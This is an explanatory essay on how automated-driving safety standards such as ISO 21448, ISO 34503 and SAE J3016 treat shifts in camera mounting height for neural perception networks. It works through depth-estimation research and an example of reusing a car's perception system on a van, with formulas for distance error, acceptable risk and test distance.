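# How automated driving safety frameworks treat sensor configurations that a learned perception system was never trained on

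## Operating domains, safety without faults, and learned perception

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and monitors the road in place of a human driver. Its developer declares it safe for a stated set of operating conditions, such as a divided motorway in dry weather or a few districts of one city, and must support that claim with evidence. Much of that evidence concerns perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into objects, distances and road layout. Neural networks now do most of this processing. Engineers train them on recorded examples instead of writing rules for them, and the recordings come from particular cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners) in particular positions on particular vehicles.

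Those positions can change, for example when a developer wants to use the same software on a taller van or when a new model year moves the windscreen camera. A vehicle's sensor configuration, or rig, is the number, type, position, orientation and field of view of its sensors. A configuration shift is a difference between the rig in use and the rig used to produce the training data. After such a shift, the network can receive images unlike any in its training data, even on the same road where the developer tested the system. Developers base their safety arguments largely on a handful of international standards, and whether those standards cover a moved camera depends on how they define a few terms.

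### A camera that breaks and a camera that works

A car with automatic emergency braking can brake hard on a motorway for no reason because the camera's image chip has failed and the braking software is receiving corrupted data. It can also do so when every component works as designed, if the software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The danger to the driver behind is the same in both cases, but engineers treat them as different problems, each covered by a separate standard.

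The ISO 26262 series covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It addresses both random hardware failures, such as a dead chip, and systematic faults, such as software bugs. Engineers who work to ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is itself safe and that danger arises only when the system departs from it.

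An automated driving system can misread a sign while working as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards of this sort. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. ISO lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the possible causes, and considers these especially relevant to functions that use machine learning. ISO 21448 is meant to complement ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. A later specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components in road vehicles. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, describe it as addressing insufficiencies that neither of the older standards covers alone.

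ISO (2022) defines two forms of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers wrote down, such as an uncommon road sign that they left out and the system therefore cannot process. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. Either one counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until someone establishes this, the correct term is "potential functional insufficiency".

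A performance insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of a scenario, starts the reaction. The braking example is close to one that ISO uses to illustrate this definition. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance on that stretch of motorway leads the system to misidentify the sign, and the performance insufficiency, perhaps a poor classifier, lies in the braking system. The hazardous braking requires both, so it would not happen without the sign or with a better classifier.

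When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one component, that component produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. The wrong output may cause hazardous vehicle behaviour on its own or only in combination with wrong outputs from other components, as when the camera and radar both miss a pedestrian. Hazardous behaviour leads to harm only if the surroundings make harm possible and nobody regains control in time. A network that has become worse at judging distance therefore does not necessarily cause a crash, and the likelihood of one depends partly on the rest of the vehicle.

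### The operational design domain

A developer assesses all of this for a particular operational design domain, or ODD, rather than for driving in general. The usual definition comes from J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation maintained by the engineering association SAE International. SAE also issues a technically equivalent version jointly with ISO, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the glossary of the British standards body BSI, reproduces the definition from the 2018 edition of J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions are described as "including, but not limited to" restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence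 of certain traffic or road characteristics, so the list is open.

ASAM, an association that develops standards for automotive simulation and testing, gives two examples of an ODD. A low-speed shuttle might have an ODD of predefined urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system might have one limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task inside its ODD but relies on a person who stands ready to take over, a Level 4 system needs no such person, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits. The ODD matters most at Levels 3 and 4, because leaving it calls for what J3016 terms "fallback", as does a system failure that affects driving. In either event, a person takes over, or the person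 or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called the "minimal risk condition". Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

J3016 says little about how to write an ODD down. That is the business of ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), which requires developers to classify their operating conditions under three headings:

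- Scenery elements are the spatially fixed parts of the surroundings, including zones, junctions and the drivable area with its geometry, lane markings, signs, edges and surface.
- Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particulates, illumination and, less obviously, connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the things that move, meaning other traffic and the subject vehicle itself.

If a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, its developer should specify that limit in the ODD, because listing a broad attribute such as rain includes every intensity of it. Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a system with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry conditions and 40 km/h in rain.

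### Where the vehicle's own sensors appear

None of the three headings in the main taxonomy of ISO 34503 is devoted to the vehicle's sensors, and the scenery attributes include school zones and grass shoulders but not cameras or their positions. A sensor attribute would fit, if anywhere, under "subject vehicle", which is listed with traffic agents under dynamic elements. A separate annex covers vehicle-internal aspects as "operational design conditions". The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements, and a note in the main text describes its contents as constraining factors "apart from the ODD".

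Other schemes differ in whether they include the vehicle's own capabilities. The German research project PEGASUS produced a model that Shinde and colleagues call the most widely adopted structured operational design domain model for scenario-based testing. Its six layers are road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary modifications, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information, and none covers the vehicle's sensors. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Mendiboure and colleagues compared the existing taxonomies and proposed a joint one with six categories, including "vehicle capabilities".

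ISO 21448 gives the clearest statement that sensors belong in the ODD. A note to its definition of the ODD includes the conditions of the driving system itself, with vehicle speed, computing capabilities and "perception sensing capabilities" as examples. This is somewhat at odds with the other ISO standard. Even the broader ISO 21448 definition does not extend to mounting position, since a camera moved up by half a metre keeps its resolution, frame rate and nominal range. The introduction to ISO 21448 does mention sensor location and mounting, but as factors that can matter for avoiding noisy output from vibration.

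These schemes allow a developer to include camera height in an ODD but do not prompt anyone to do so. ISO 34503 permits extra attributes if whoever adds one gives it a suitable place in the hierarchy, a justification and an objective measurement. Camera height, measured in centimetres, would easily meet these requirements.

Leaving sensor configuration out of the ODD affects both testing and monitoring on the road. Under ISO 34503, developers derive test scenarios from the ODD and then analyse coverage, the share of the defined conditions that the tests have exercised. This analysis cannot reveal that a parameter missing from the definition is untested. For monitoring, ISO describes a driving system that perceives its surroundings in near real time and compares these external conditions with the ODD, so that it can slow down, hand over or stop when the two diverge. This comparison doesn't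 cover the vehicle's own sensor configuration. It also depends on the same perception that a configuration shift may have damaged, although a rain sensor or a map would still give correct information with the camera in the wrong place.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 classifies the scenarios within an ODD by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four combinations with the numbers engineers use for them. The examples here all involve the same camera-based braking system, now on a suburban road.

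1. Known and not hazardous. The car ahead stops at a junction in daylight. The developers have tested this many times and the system brakes correctly.
2. Known and hazardous. A pedestrian crosses with a low sun directly behind him. The developers know that glare washes out the image and that the system sometimes brakes too late.
3. Unknown and hazardous. Two people carry a large mirror across the road, the network reports an empty street, and nobody on the team has ever considered the possibility.
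4. Unknown and not hazardous. A carnival procession in animal costumes crosses the road. Nobody tested for it, and the system brakes anyway.

(The third example cheats. Once somebody has written it down, the scenario is known, and it belongs in area 2.)

The SOTIF process aims to shrink areas 2 and 3. Developers can shrink area 2 by improving the system until a scenario becomes harmless, for instance with a camera that copes better with glare, or by restricting the function so that it no longer operates in that scenario. Area 3 shrinks as they discover its scenarios through analysis, simulation or long-distance driving, but each discovery enlarges area 2 until they deal with the new scenario. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* bases the final safety claim on proof of safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of encountering unknown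 unsafe ones.

Developers need a number, or at least a rule, to decide whether risk is "sufficiently low". They specify an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, and compare it with the residual risk that remains after all measures have been taken. They then choose a validation target to show that the criterion is met, for example an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO doesn't set the numbers, which have to come from society's moral judgements. It adopts ISO 26262's definition of unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

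Kilometres driven with one sensor rig are evidence about that rig, but whether they are also evidence about another depends on the perception software and how engineers produce it.

### How training ties a network to its cameras

A perception network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. To train one, engineers collect images and attach to each a label with the correct answer, perhaps the outline of every vehicle or the distance to every point in the scene. A training program feeds in an image, measures how far the network's output lies from the label, works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the error, and nudges all the weights a little that way. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Written out, it searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average error small:

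$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network and $L$ the measure of error.

The sum includes only the recorded images. Two networks can reach the same low average and still give quite different answers on an image from somewhere else, and the average does not show which one would be right. Engineers can reasonably expect good performance on new images from the same distribution as the training images. For driving data, that distribution reflects the roads, the weather and the times of day in which the vehicles recorded, as well as the sensor rig they carried. If every vehicle had its front camera mounted at the same height, training could not separate what is true of roads from what is true of roads as they appear from that height.

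Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on SOTIF and name two relevant weaknesses of learned systems. A system that lacks generalisation reacts unpredictably to something new, and one that lacks robustness behaves inconsistently on nearly identical inputs. Moving a camera could expose either weakness. Raising it a few centimetres changes the picture slightly, while raising it half a metre may produce views that appear nowhere in the training data.

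Engineers describe a camera by two sets of numbers. The extrinsics give its position and orientation on the vehicle. The intrinsics give its focal length and other optical parameters, such as the point where the optical axis meets the image. Leaving lens distortion aside, the two together determine where a point in the world lands in the picture:

$$s\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix} = K\,\big(R\,X + t\big)$$

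$X$ is the point's position relative to the vehicle, and $u$ and $v$ are its column and row in the image. The matrix $K$ holds the intrinsics, the rotation $R$ and the offset $t$ are the extrinsics, and the scale factor $s$ is the point's depth in front of the camera. For a level, forward-facing camera, a change of height alters only one number in $t$. This shifts nearby road surface in the image more than distant road surface, which can disturb distance estimates. It also changes which objects block the view of others. Stretching an old image can't reproduce this second effect, because a higher camera records things that the lower one could not see.

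Some networks take the camera's calibration (its extrinsics and intrinsics) as input along with the image. Others take only the image, so their weights implicitly encode the geometry of the training rig. Bird's-eye-view networks usually belong to the first group. They combine images from several cameras into one top-down map of the vehicle's surroundings, measured in metres, and use the calibration to place each image's content on that map. Correct calibration solves only part of the problem, because the network must still recognise a car from angles that may be missing from its training images.

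Researchers mainly use two scores to measure how much performance drops after a configuration shift. One is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a network places a car's 4-by-2-metre footprint one metre too far forward, the overlap is 6 square metres, the combined area is 10, and the IoU is 0.6.

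Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a network detects whole objects. For each class of object, it summarises what fraction of the network's detections are real and what fraction of the real objects it finds, across all confidence thresholds. It then averages the results over the classes. The criterion for finding an object is set by convention, often as a minimum IoU or a maximum distance between centres. Both scores measure one network's performance on one set of test images. If those images came from the training rig, a high score does little to predict performance on another rig.

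Suppose a developer fits a tested system to a taller vehicle, which puts the front camera 45 cm higher than on any vehicle that gathered training data. The camera works, so there is no fault for the ISO 26262 measures to detect. Road, weather and traffic all lie inside the ODD, so checking external conditions against it reveals no problem. Under J3016, fallback is required after a system failure or an exit from the ODD, and neither has occurred. ISO 21448 defines fallback more broadly, to cover the detection of a functional insufficiency as well, but this helps only once the insufficiency has been detected, which leaves open where in the framework that would happen.

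## A depth network that relied on a fixed camera height

A single camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so a small car nearby and a larger one further away can produce the same image. A depth network still outputs a distance for every pixel, often with an error of only a few per cent on roads like those in its training data. It does this by using image features that vary with distance. Which of these features it uses determines whether its output stays correct after someone moves the camera.

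van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, investigated this in four published networks. They used images from KITTI, a dataset that researchers recorded in and around Karlsruhe with cameras fixed rigidly to a car. Their most detailed tests concerned MonoDepth, a network by Godard and colleagues that learned depth from stereo pairs, meaning images from two cameras side by side.

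### Separating position from size

When a car drives away from the camera, it shrinks in the image and its tyres move up towards the horizon. A network could use either change to estimate the car's distance. To test the two separately, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others, in places where a car could plausibly stand. In one set of images, the car shrank and moved up together, as it would in reality. In the second, it moved up but kept its size, and in the third, it shrank while its tyres stayed on the same row of pixels. The simulated distance ranged from one to three times the original.

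With both cues present, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance. With position alone, they were slightly too high and more widely scattered. With size alone, they did not change, even when a car was shown at a third of its original size. The other three networks also ignored size, although their developers had trained them differently, two of them on video. Van Dijk and de Croon concluded that the behaviour probably did not depend much on a network's design or training method. A later blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, reproduced the MonoDepth results.

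A network that relies on position can in principle estimate the distance to objects that never appeared in its training data, because it needs only the point where the object touches the ground. But MonoDepth often missed that point. It treated a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road as flat road surface until the researchers painted a black shadow underneath them, like the one under nearly every car in KITTI. Even then, it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors.

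### What a different height does to the distance

The link between vertical position and distance is simple geometry. Suppose a camera looks horizontally from a height $Y$ above a flat road, and an object stands on the road at distance $Z$. The line of sight to the object's ground-contact point drops by $Y$ over the distance $Z$. Inside the camera, the same line meets the image $y$ pixels below the horizon, with a focal length of $f$ pixels. The two triangles are similar, so

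$$\frac{y}{f} = \frac{Y}{Z} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad Z = \frac{fY}{y}$$

The corresponding formula for apparent size is $Z = fH/h$, where $H$ is the object's real height and $h$ is its height in the image. This formula does not include camera height, so a network that judged distance by size would be much less sensitive to a raised camera.

If one car gathered all the training images, $f$ and $Y$ never changed, and the weights can encode their product as a constant. When the camera then moves to a new height, the network's output still reflects the old one:

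$$Z_{\text{output}} = \frac{f\,Y_{\text{training}}}{y} = Z \cdot \frac{Y_{\text{training}}}{Y_{\text{actual}}}$$

The error is the same percentage at every distance. KITTI's camera sat 1.65 m above the road, according to a table of datasets by Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023), in *GenDepth*. With a focal length of 720 pixels and an object 40 m away, the formula gives these results for a network that keeps the KITTI height:

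| Actual camera height | Contact point below horizon | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 m | 29.7 pixels | 40 m |
| 2.10 m | 37.8 pixels | about 31 m |
| 1.20 m | 21.6 pixels | 55 m |

The taller mounting is quite ordinary. The same table lists an average of 2.115 m for the front camera in Waymo's public dataset.

The lower camera is more dangerous for braking. Suppose the vehicle is approaching a stationary car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), so that the extra 15 m corresponds to 0.75 seconds of travel. Braking at 5 m/s² from that speed takes 40 m, so the vehicle should start braking when the real gap is 40 m, but it doesn't because the network's output is 55 m. By the time the output has fallen to 40 m, the real gap is 29 m, and a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² hits the car at about 10 m/s. It could avoid the crash by braking at nearly 7 m/s², if the road surface allows that. The higher camera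 makes the vehicle brake about 11 m, or 0.55 seconds, early, which can surprise the driver behind but leaves more room in front.

The effect of the error also depends on the rest of the vehicle. A braking system that divides the network's distance by the speed from the wheel sensors calculates 2.75 seconds to impact when the true figure is 2. A system that instead calculates closing speed from successive network distances gets the correct time, because the same factor inflates both distance and speed and cancels out in the division.

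### Pitch and roll, which the study did measure

Van Dijk and de Croon measured whether the networks corrected for pitch (the camera tilting up or down) and roll (tilting sideways). They did not vary camera height, so the distances in the table are calculated from the formula, on the assumption that the network still uses the camera height from its training.

A car pitches slightly whenever it brakes or crosses a bump, so the horizon in the original KITTI images already moves by about 10 pixels either way. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) found the horizon's true position with the car's laser scanner and compared it with the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map. Regressing one on the other gave a slope of 0.60, where 1 would mean the network corrected fully for the pitch and 0 would mean it assumed a fixed camera. They then imitated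 larger tilts of 2 to 3 degrees by cropping the images at different heights. The preprint gives a slope of 0.71 for this test. All four networks underestimated the shift.

Pitch therefore causes distance errors even when the camera is at the right height. If the nose of the car dips by 0.8 degrees, the horizon moves by 10 pixels at a focal length of 720. With a slope of 0.71, about 3 of those pixels remain uncorrected. By the formula, this causes an error of roughly 4 m for the object at 40 m, although the correction for individual objects may not match the correction for the road surface. Van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that the networks' estimates for obstacles shifted with pitch. They also tested roll, using crops tilted by up to 10 degrees, and again every network detected the tilt but underestimated it.

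A network might also partially correct for height, in which case the errors in the table are too large. The image contains the information needed for this, because on a flat road the horizon crosses every object at the height of the camera. It crosses a standing adult near eye level when the camera is at 1.65 m and at the chest when it is at 1.20 m. But a network can use this only if it uses the known sizes of objects, and none of the four used that cue. The assumption of a fixed height is therefore plausible for these networks, though unproven. The researchers were unsure of the cause, but suggested too little variation in the training images or some property of convolutional networks, the type they tested.

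### Experiments that moved the camera vertically

Koledić and colleagues trained a network similar to MonoDepth on images from CARLA, an open driving simulator, with the virtual camera at 1.5 m, then lowered the camera to 1.2 m and changed nothing else. The outlines of objects stayed sharp, but the depth estimates for the road and everything standing on it became much less accurate. The loss of the vertical-position cue explained most of the lost accuracy. Some of the errors did not fit this explanation, so the network must have used other cues as well.

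In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested two networks that detect vehicles in three dimensions from a single camera. They trained both in CARLA at the height of a passenger car's camera, then tested them with the camera up to 0.70 m lower and 0.76 m higher. One of them, GUP Net, placed vehicles on average 0.53 m too far away at the lowest position and 0.63 m too near at the highest. These errors are in the directions that the formula predicts but are far smaller. With a training height of about 1.5 m, a network that assumed a fixed height would misplace a car 20 m away by about 17 m after the camera dropped by 0.70 m. Detectors may be making more use of apparent size than the 2019 networks did. The average also leaves out part of the error, because it includes only the vehicles that the detector found and because errors in opposite directions cancel.

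Detection suffered badly all the same. GUP Net's average precision, at a minimum IoU of 0.7, fell from 53.8% to 9.5% with the low camera and to 7.2% with the high one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the predicted depths with the true ones, the scores recovered to 34.8% and 39.0%, a larger gain than from correcting any other single quantity. (Systems that combine several cameras lose accuracy after such changes too.)

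Precision barely changed when Kumar and colleagues told the network where its camera was, by supplying the position and direction of each pixel's line of sight as an extra input. It was 8.4% for the low camera and 10.1% for the high one. *GenDepth* offers the explanation that if all the real training images come from one rig, the camera input is always the same, so training doesn't teach the network to use it. To address this, Koledić and colleagues added simulated images from many camera heights and trained the network so that it could not easily distinguish simulated scenes from real ones. On DDAD, a driving dataset from a different rig, their network's error was 12%, compared with 22% to 38% for networks trained on KITTI alone.

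The formula can also make the correction outside the network. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of GUP Net that located each vehicle's ground-contact point and computed its distance from the new camera height. Its errors went the other way, placing vehicles too near when the camera was low and too far when it was high. They offer a proof of this trend, but the proof drops a term about as large as the one it keeps. Without that approximation, the formula gives the exact distance whenever the contact point is right, so the errors probably came from misplaced contact points. Averaging this estimate with the ordinary one brought the mean depth error close to zero, but precision rose only to 19.5% and 27.3%, while networks trained at those heights reached 71.0% and 62.3%. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), which includes this work as a chapter, acknowledges that the method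 does not fully solve the problem.

### Models that take camera parameters as input

Most current depth models that adapt to different cameras use the camera's intrinsics, mainly focal length. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes this as a prominent line of research. Some models need the focal length as an input and others, such as Depth Pro, estimate it from the image, but neither method supplies the camera's height.

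Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, compared the two kinds of correction on real driving data. One version of their network corrected only for focal length. In another, the network predicted the image row of the ground beneath each point, and the ground-contact formula converted that row into distance using the current camera's height, pitch and intrinsics. They trained each version on a single dataset and tested it on others. The figures are average errors as a percentage of the true distance:

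| Trained on → tested on | No correction | Focal length only | Height, pitch and intrinsics |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → KITTI | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 31.6 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 18.3 | 18.2 | 8.3 |
| DDAD → KITTI | 59.4 | 12.5 | 22.2 |

In the third row, the focal-length correction barely helped, and Koledić and colleagues think this is probably because Waymo's cameras are mounted higher. The experiment cannot isolate height, because the roads and the other camera parameters also changed. In the last row, the result was poor even though DDAD's camera sat only 9 cm lower than KITTI's, and the researchers suspect calibration errors.

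The largest models train on millions of images from many different cameras, which should make them less dependent on any one height. Metric3D, which corrects for focal length, had an error of about 11% on DDAD at its preferred resolution. The evidence on height is mostly indirect. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) found that these models still fail in everyday scenes, mostly by getting the overall scale wrong while the relative layout is right. Assuming a fixed camera height would produce this pattern, but so would using the wrong focal length. The weakness varies greatly between models. In one set of results, Depth Pro got the scale roughly right for only 33% of images, or 37% when given the true intrinsics, while the corresponding figures for MoGe-2 were 94% and 95%.

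*Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a slight camera roll substantially degrades the output of leading depth models, a problem that van Dijk and de Croon described in 2019. *AerialMetric* (2026) tested changes in height with drones and found that the accuracy of MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2 dropped steeply when the camera rose from 80 m to 120 m. Those altitudes are so far from road driving that the result is weak evidence for the effect of moving a car's camera by half a metre. In road vehicles, dependence on height clearly persists in the single-camera detectors that Kumar and colleagues tested. It remains likely in the large depth models, but has not been measured.

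A correction that uses the camera's height also needs that height to be correct. *UrbanVGGT* (2026), a method for measuring pavement widths in Google Street View images, sets its scale by assuming a camera height of 2.5 m. Changing this to 2.0 m made the widths 0.38 m too small on average, and changing it to 3.0 m made them 0.26 m too large. Likewise, if a workshop fits a car's camera at 2.10 m and the calibration file still lists 1.65 m, the formula again places an object 40 m away at only 31 m.

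## A raised camera taken through ISO 21448

Suppose a developer sells a passenger car with an automated driving system. The front camera sits 1.65 m above the road, and every training image came from that height. The developer now wants to put the system into a van, with the camera at 2.10 m and the same lens, image sensor, network and weights. If the network still estimates distance as though the camera were at 1.65 m, a car that is 40 m away will be placed at about 31 m.

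A developer following ISO 21448 works through clauses 5 to 13, which lead from the specification to use on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises what each clause requires.

### The van's specification (clause 5)

ISO (2022) defines the intended functionality at the level of the whole vehicle, so the specification may contain a sentence such as "the vehicle brakes for stationary vehicles in its lane", which applies to both the car and the van. The camera's height appears at a lower level, on the drawing of its bracket and perhaps in a requirement for the perception network.

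ISO's term "insufficiency of specification" also includes gaps in derived requirements, even if a company keeps these in a database and does not call them a specification. Some of these requirements follow from assumptions built into other components. Here, the network depends on a camera height near 1.65 m. Somebody should have turned that assumption into a requirement, but a team that has only ever used one height has little reason to think of it.

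The gap is even easier to miss when the network comes from a supplier. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", a component not designed for a particular vehicle. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the carmaker checks those assumptions against the actual vehicle. ISO 21448 provides for a "SOTIF-related element out of context" in section 4.4.3. Bosch's *SOTIF strategy for the validation of a GNSS based vehicle localization sensor* covers what may be such an element, a satellite positioning sensor that Bosch validated with test drives, simulations and fault injection.

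For a camera network, the supplier's assumptions should include a range of mounting heights. The van's engineers could tell from "tested from 1.50 to 1.80 m" that 2.10 m is outside the range, but "suitable for passenger cars" would be too vague. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI components, similarly requires developers to identify cases in which an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its input space, and to report them to the team that builds the surrounding system.

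### Hazards and acceptable rates (clause 6)

The developer next lists the vehicle's possible hazardous behaviours and drops those that people can generally control or that cannot cause harm. Unintended braking, an example from the standard, stays on the list because a driver close behind may be unable to stop. The developer must still consider camera height here even if the ODD leaves it out because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, this analysis extends beyond the ODD.

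The van's list will look much like the car's, but the likelihoods will differ. Underestimated distances make needless braking more likely, and the same error shifts objects sideways. A system that works from a single camera can calculate an object's sideways position as

$$X = \frac{Z\,x}{f}$$

where $Z$ is its distance, $x$ its offset in pixels from the middle of the image and $f$ the focal length. If $Z$ is 21% too short, so is $X$. The near side of a parked car 2 m to the right of the van's centre line then appears at 1.57 m. For a van 2 m wide, the apparent gap shrinks from 1 m to 57 cm, and the system may brake or swerve for a car that is not in its way. The network may also miss vehicles altogether, as the detectors that Kumar and colleagues tested often did, so the van may brake late or not at all.

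The developer then sets an acceptance criterion for each hazardous behaviour. In ISO's braking example, needless braking must not occur more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer calculates the average distance between such collisions, which does not depend on the camera, by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of these collisions that year.

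This comparison is strict, since most needless braking harms nobody. ISO therefore allows the developer to convert an acceptable rate of harm, $A_H$, into an acceptable rate of the behaviour itself, $R_{HB}$:

$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(S\mid C)\,P(C\mid E)\,P(E\mid HB)}$$

$P(E\mid HB)$ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could do harm, for example with another vehicle close behind. $P(C\mid E)$ is the probability that nobody can control the situation, and $P(S\mid C)$ is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count. As an invented example, suppose society accepts one collision per million km, another vehicle is close behind in one case in five, half of those drivers cannot avoid a collision, and every collision is severe enough to count. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, so needless braking is acceptable up to once per 100,000 km.

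The probabilities for the car may not hold for the van. A driver following a van cannot see past it and may react later to what happens ahead. If three in four drivers behind the van fail to avoid the collision, the acceptable rate falls to one per 150,000 km, for a reason unrelated to the camera.

Neither figure determines how large a distance error the developer can tolerate at 2.10 m. Setting that tolerance means breaking a vehicle-level criterion down into the performance of a component, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for being vague about how to do this.

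### Three ways to read the change (clause 7)

Clause 7 requires a systematic search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. As *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains with an example, the search covers individual elements as well as the whole vehicle, so it should include the perception network. But developers could describe the raised camera in three ways, each with different consequences.

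They could treat the van as a new design, return to clause 5, repeat the whole process, and use evidence from the car only after checking that it still held. This is the safest approach and the most expensive. The standard partly supports it, because the process restarts after a functional modification. But ISO defines a functional modification as an alteration of a functional specification. If the car's specification never mentioned camera height, raising the camera does not alter the specification, and a project manager could truthfully record that there was no functional modification.

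The change could instead reveal an insufficiency of specification, since nobody stated the heights at which the network had to work. The developers would have to add that requirement, which would remain in place for the next vehicle, and check whether the network meets it. The gap may never have contributed to hazardous behaviour on the car, so it is only a potential insufficiency until someone tests the van. *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that the standard has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying insufficiencies of specification.

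The third option is to treat the camera's height as a triggering condition. A triggering condition belongs to a scenario, which consists of scenes, and ISO 21448 allows a scene to include aspects of the vehicle itself, such as tyre pressure. If tyre pressure qualifies, camera height should too. The developers would add "camera at 2.10 m" to their list of potential triggering conditions, evaluate how the system responds and decide whether the response is acceptable.

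A permanent condition makes a poor trigger, though. An annex to the standard estimates the rate of a hazardous behaviour by multiplying the frequency of its trigger by the probability of the behaviour when the trigger is present. This works well for a rare trigger such as low sun. The van's camera is always at 2.10 m, so treating its height as a separate factor does not help estimate the rate.

It makes most sense to treat the change to the van as a new design and to record the missing height range as a potential insufficiency of specification. The triggering conditions are ordinary road features that cause trouble when seen from the new height, perhaps a crest or a parked car whose tyres are hidden behind a barrier. The developers cannot reasonably claim that the problem was unforeseeable. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) quotes a passage of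 the standard that refers to known potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions "based on external information or lessons learnt", and published experiments on camera height are external information.

### Modifications and restrictions (clause 8)

If the van's response is unacceptable, the developer has to make a change under Clause 8, which covers system modifications, functional restrictions and handing authority back to the driver. The developer could retrain the network on images taken from 2.10 m, add a radar to check distances, or mount the camera lower.

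A speed limit takes less work and makes a rear-end collision less severe, but it does not correct the estimate that causes the needless braking. A system that divides the network's distance estimate by the vehicle's speed underestimates the time to impact by 21% at both 30 km/h and 100 km/h. Excluding the condition from the ODD works for heavy rain, but this van's camera is always raised, so the exclusion would rule out the van.

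After any of these changes, the developer updates the specification and goes through the process again.

### What counts as evidence (clauses 9 to 11)

Under clause 9, the developer chooses and justifies test methods and validation targets. The tests have to cover enough of the relevant scenarios, both known and unknown, and it is hard to show that any list of scenarios does this. Clause 10 deals with known scenarios and has separate parts for sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system.

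A test of camera height fits naturally into sensing verification, and developers have some freedom over what it contains. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the 2019 preliminary edition of ISO 21448 listed aspects to consider when testing perception but left open how to carry out the tests. The planning tests also need review, even though the planner does not process images. The developer verified the planner with the perception errors typical of a camera at 1.65 m, and the errors at 2.10 m may be larger or all in one direction.

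The distance that test vehicles have to drive follows from the acceptable rate. If they must show with confidence $1-\alpha$ that hazardous behaviour is no more frequent than $R_{HB}$, and no such behaviour occurs during the test, the required distance is

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{R_{HB}}$$

For 95% confidence, the required test distance is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, divided by the acceptable rate of needless braking. The car's acceptable rate was one needless braking per 100,000 km, so it needed 300,000 km. The van needs 450,000 km. The test fails if the vehicle brakes needlessly even once within the required distance.

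Developers will want to avoid repeating all that driving when only a bracket has changed. ISO 21448 allows them to shorten the distance by using expert knowledge of similar systems, but only if the systems are similar in the respects that matter. Betschinske and colleagues examined a method that reuses recordings from an earlier generation of vehicles and found that the developer must first show that the recordings lead to a valid estimate. They call this a "missing link" for future research. They also know of no established method for adjusting values from an earlier system to fit a new one.

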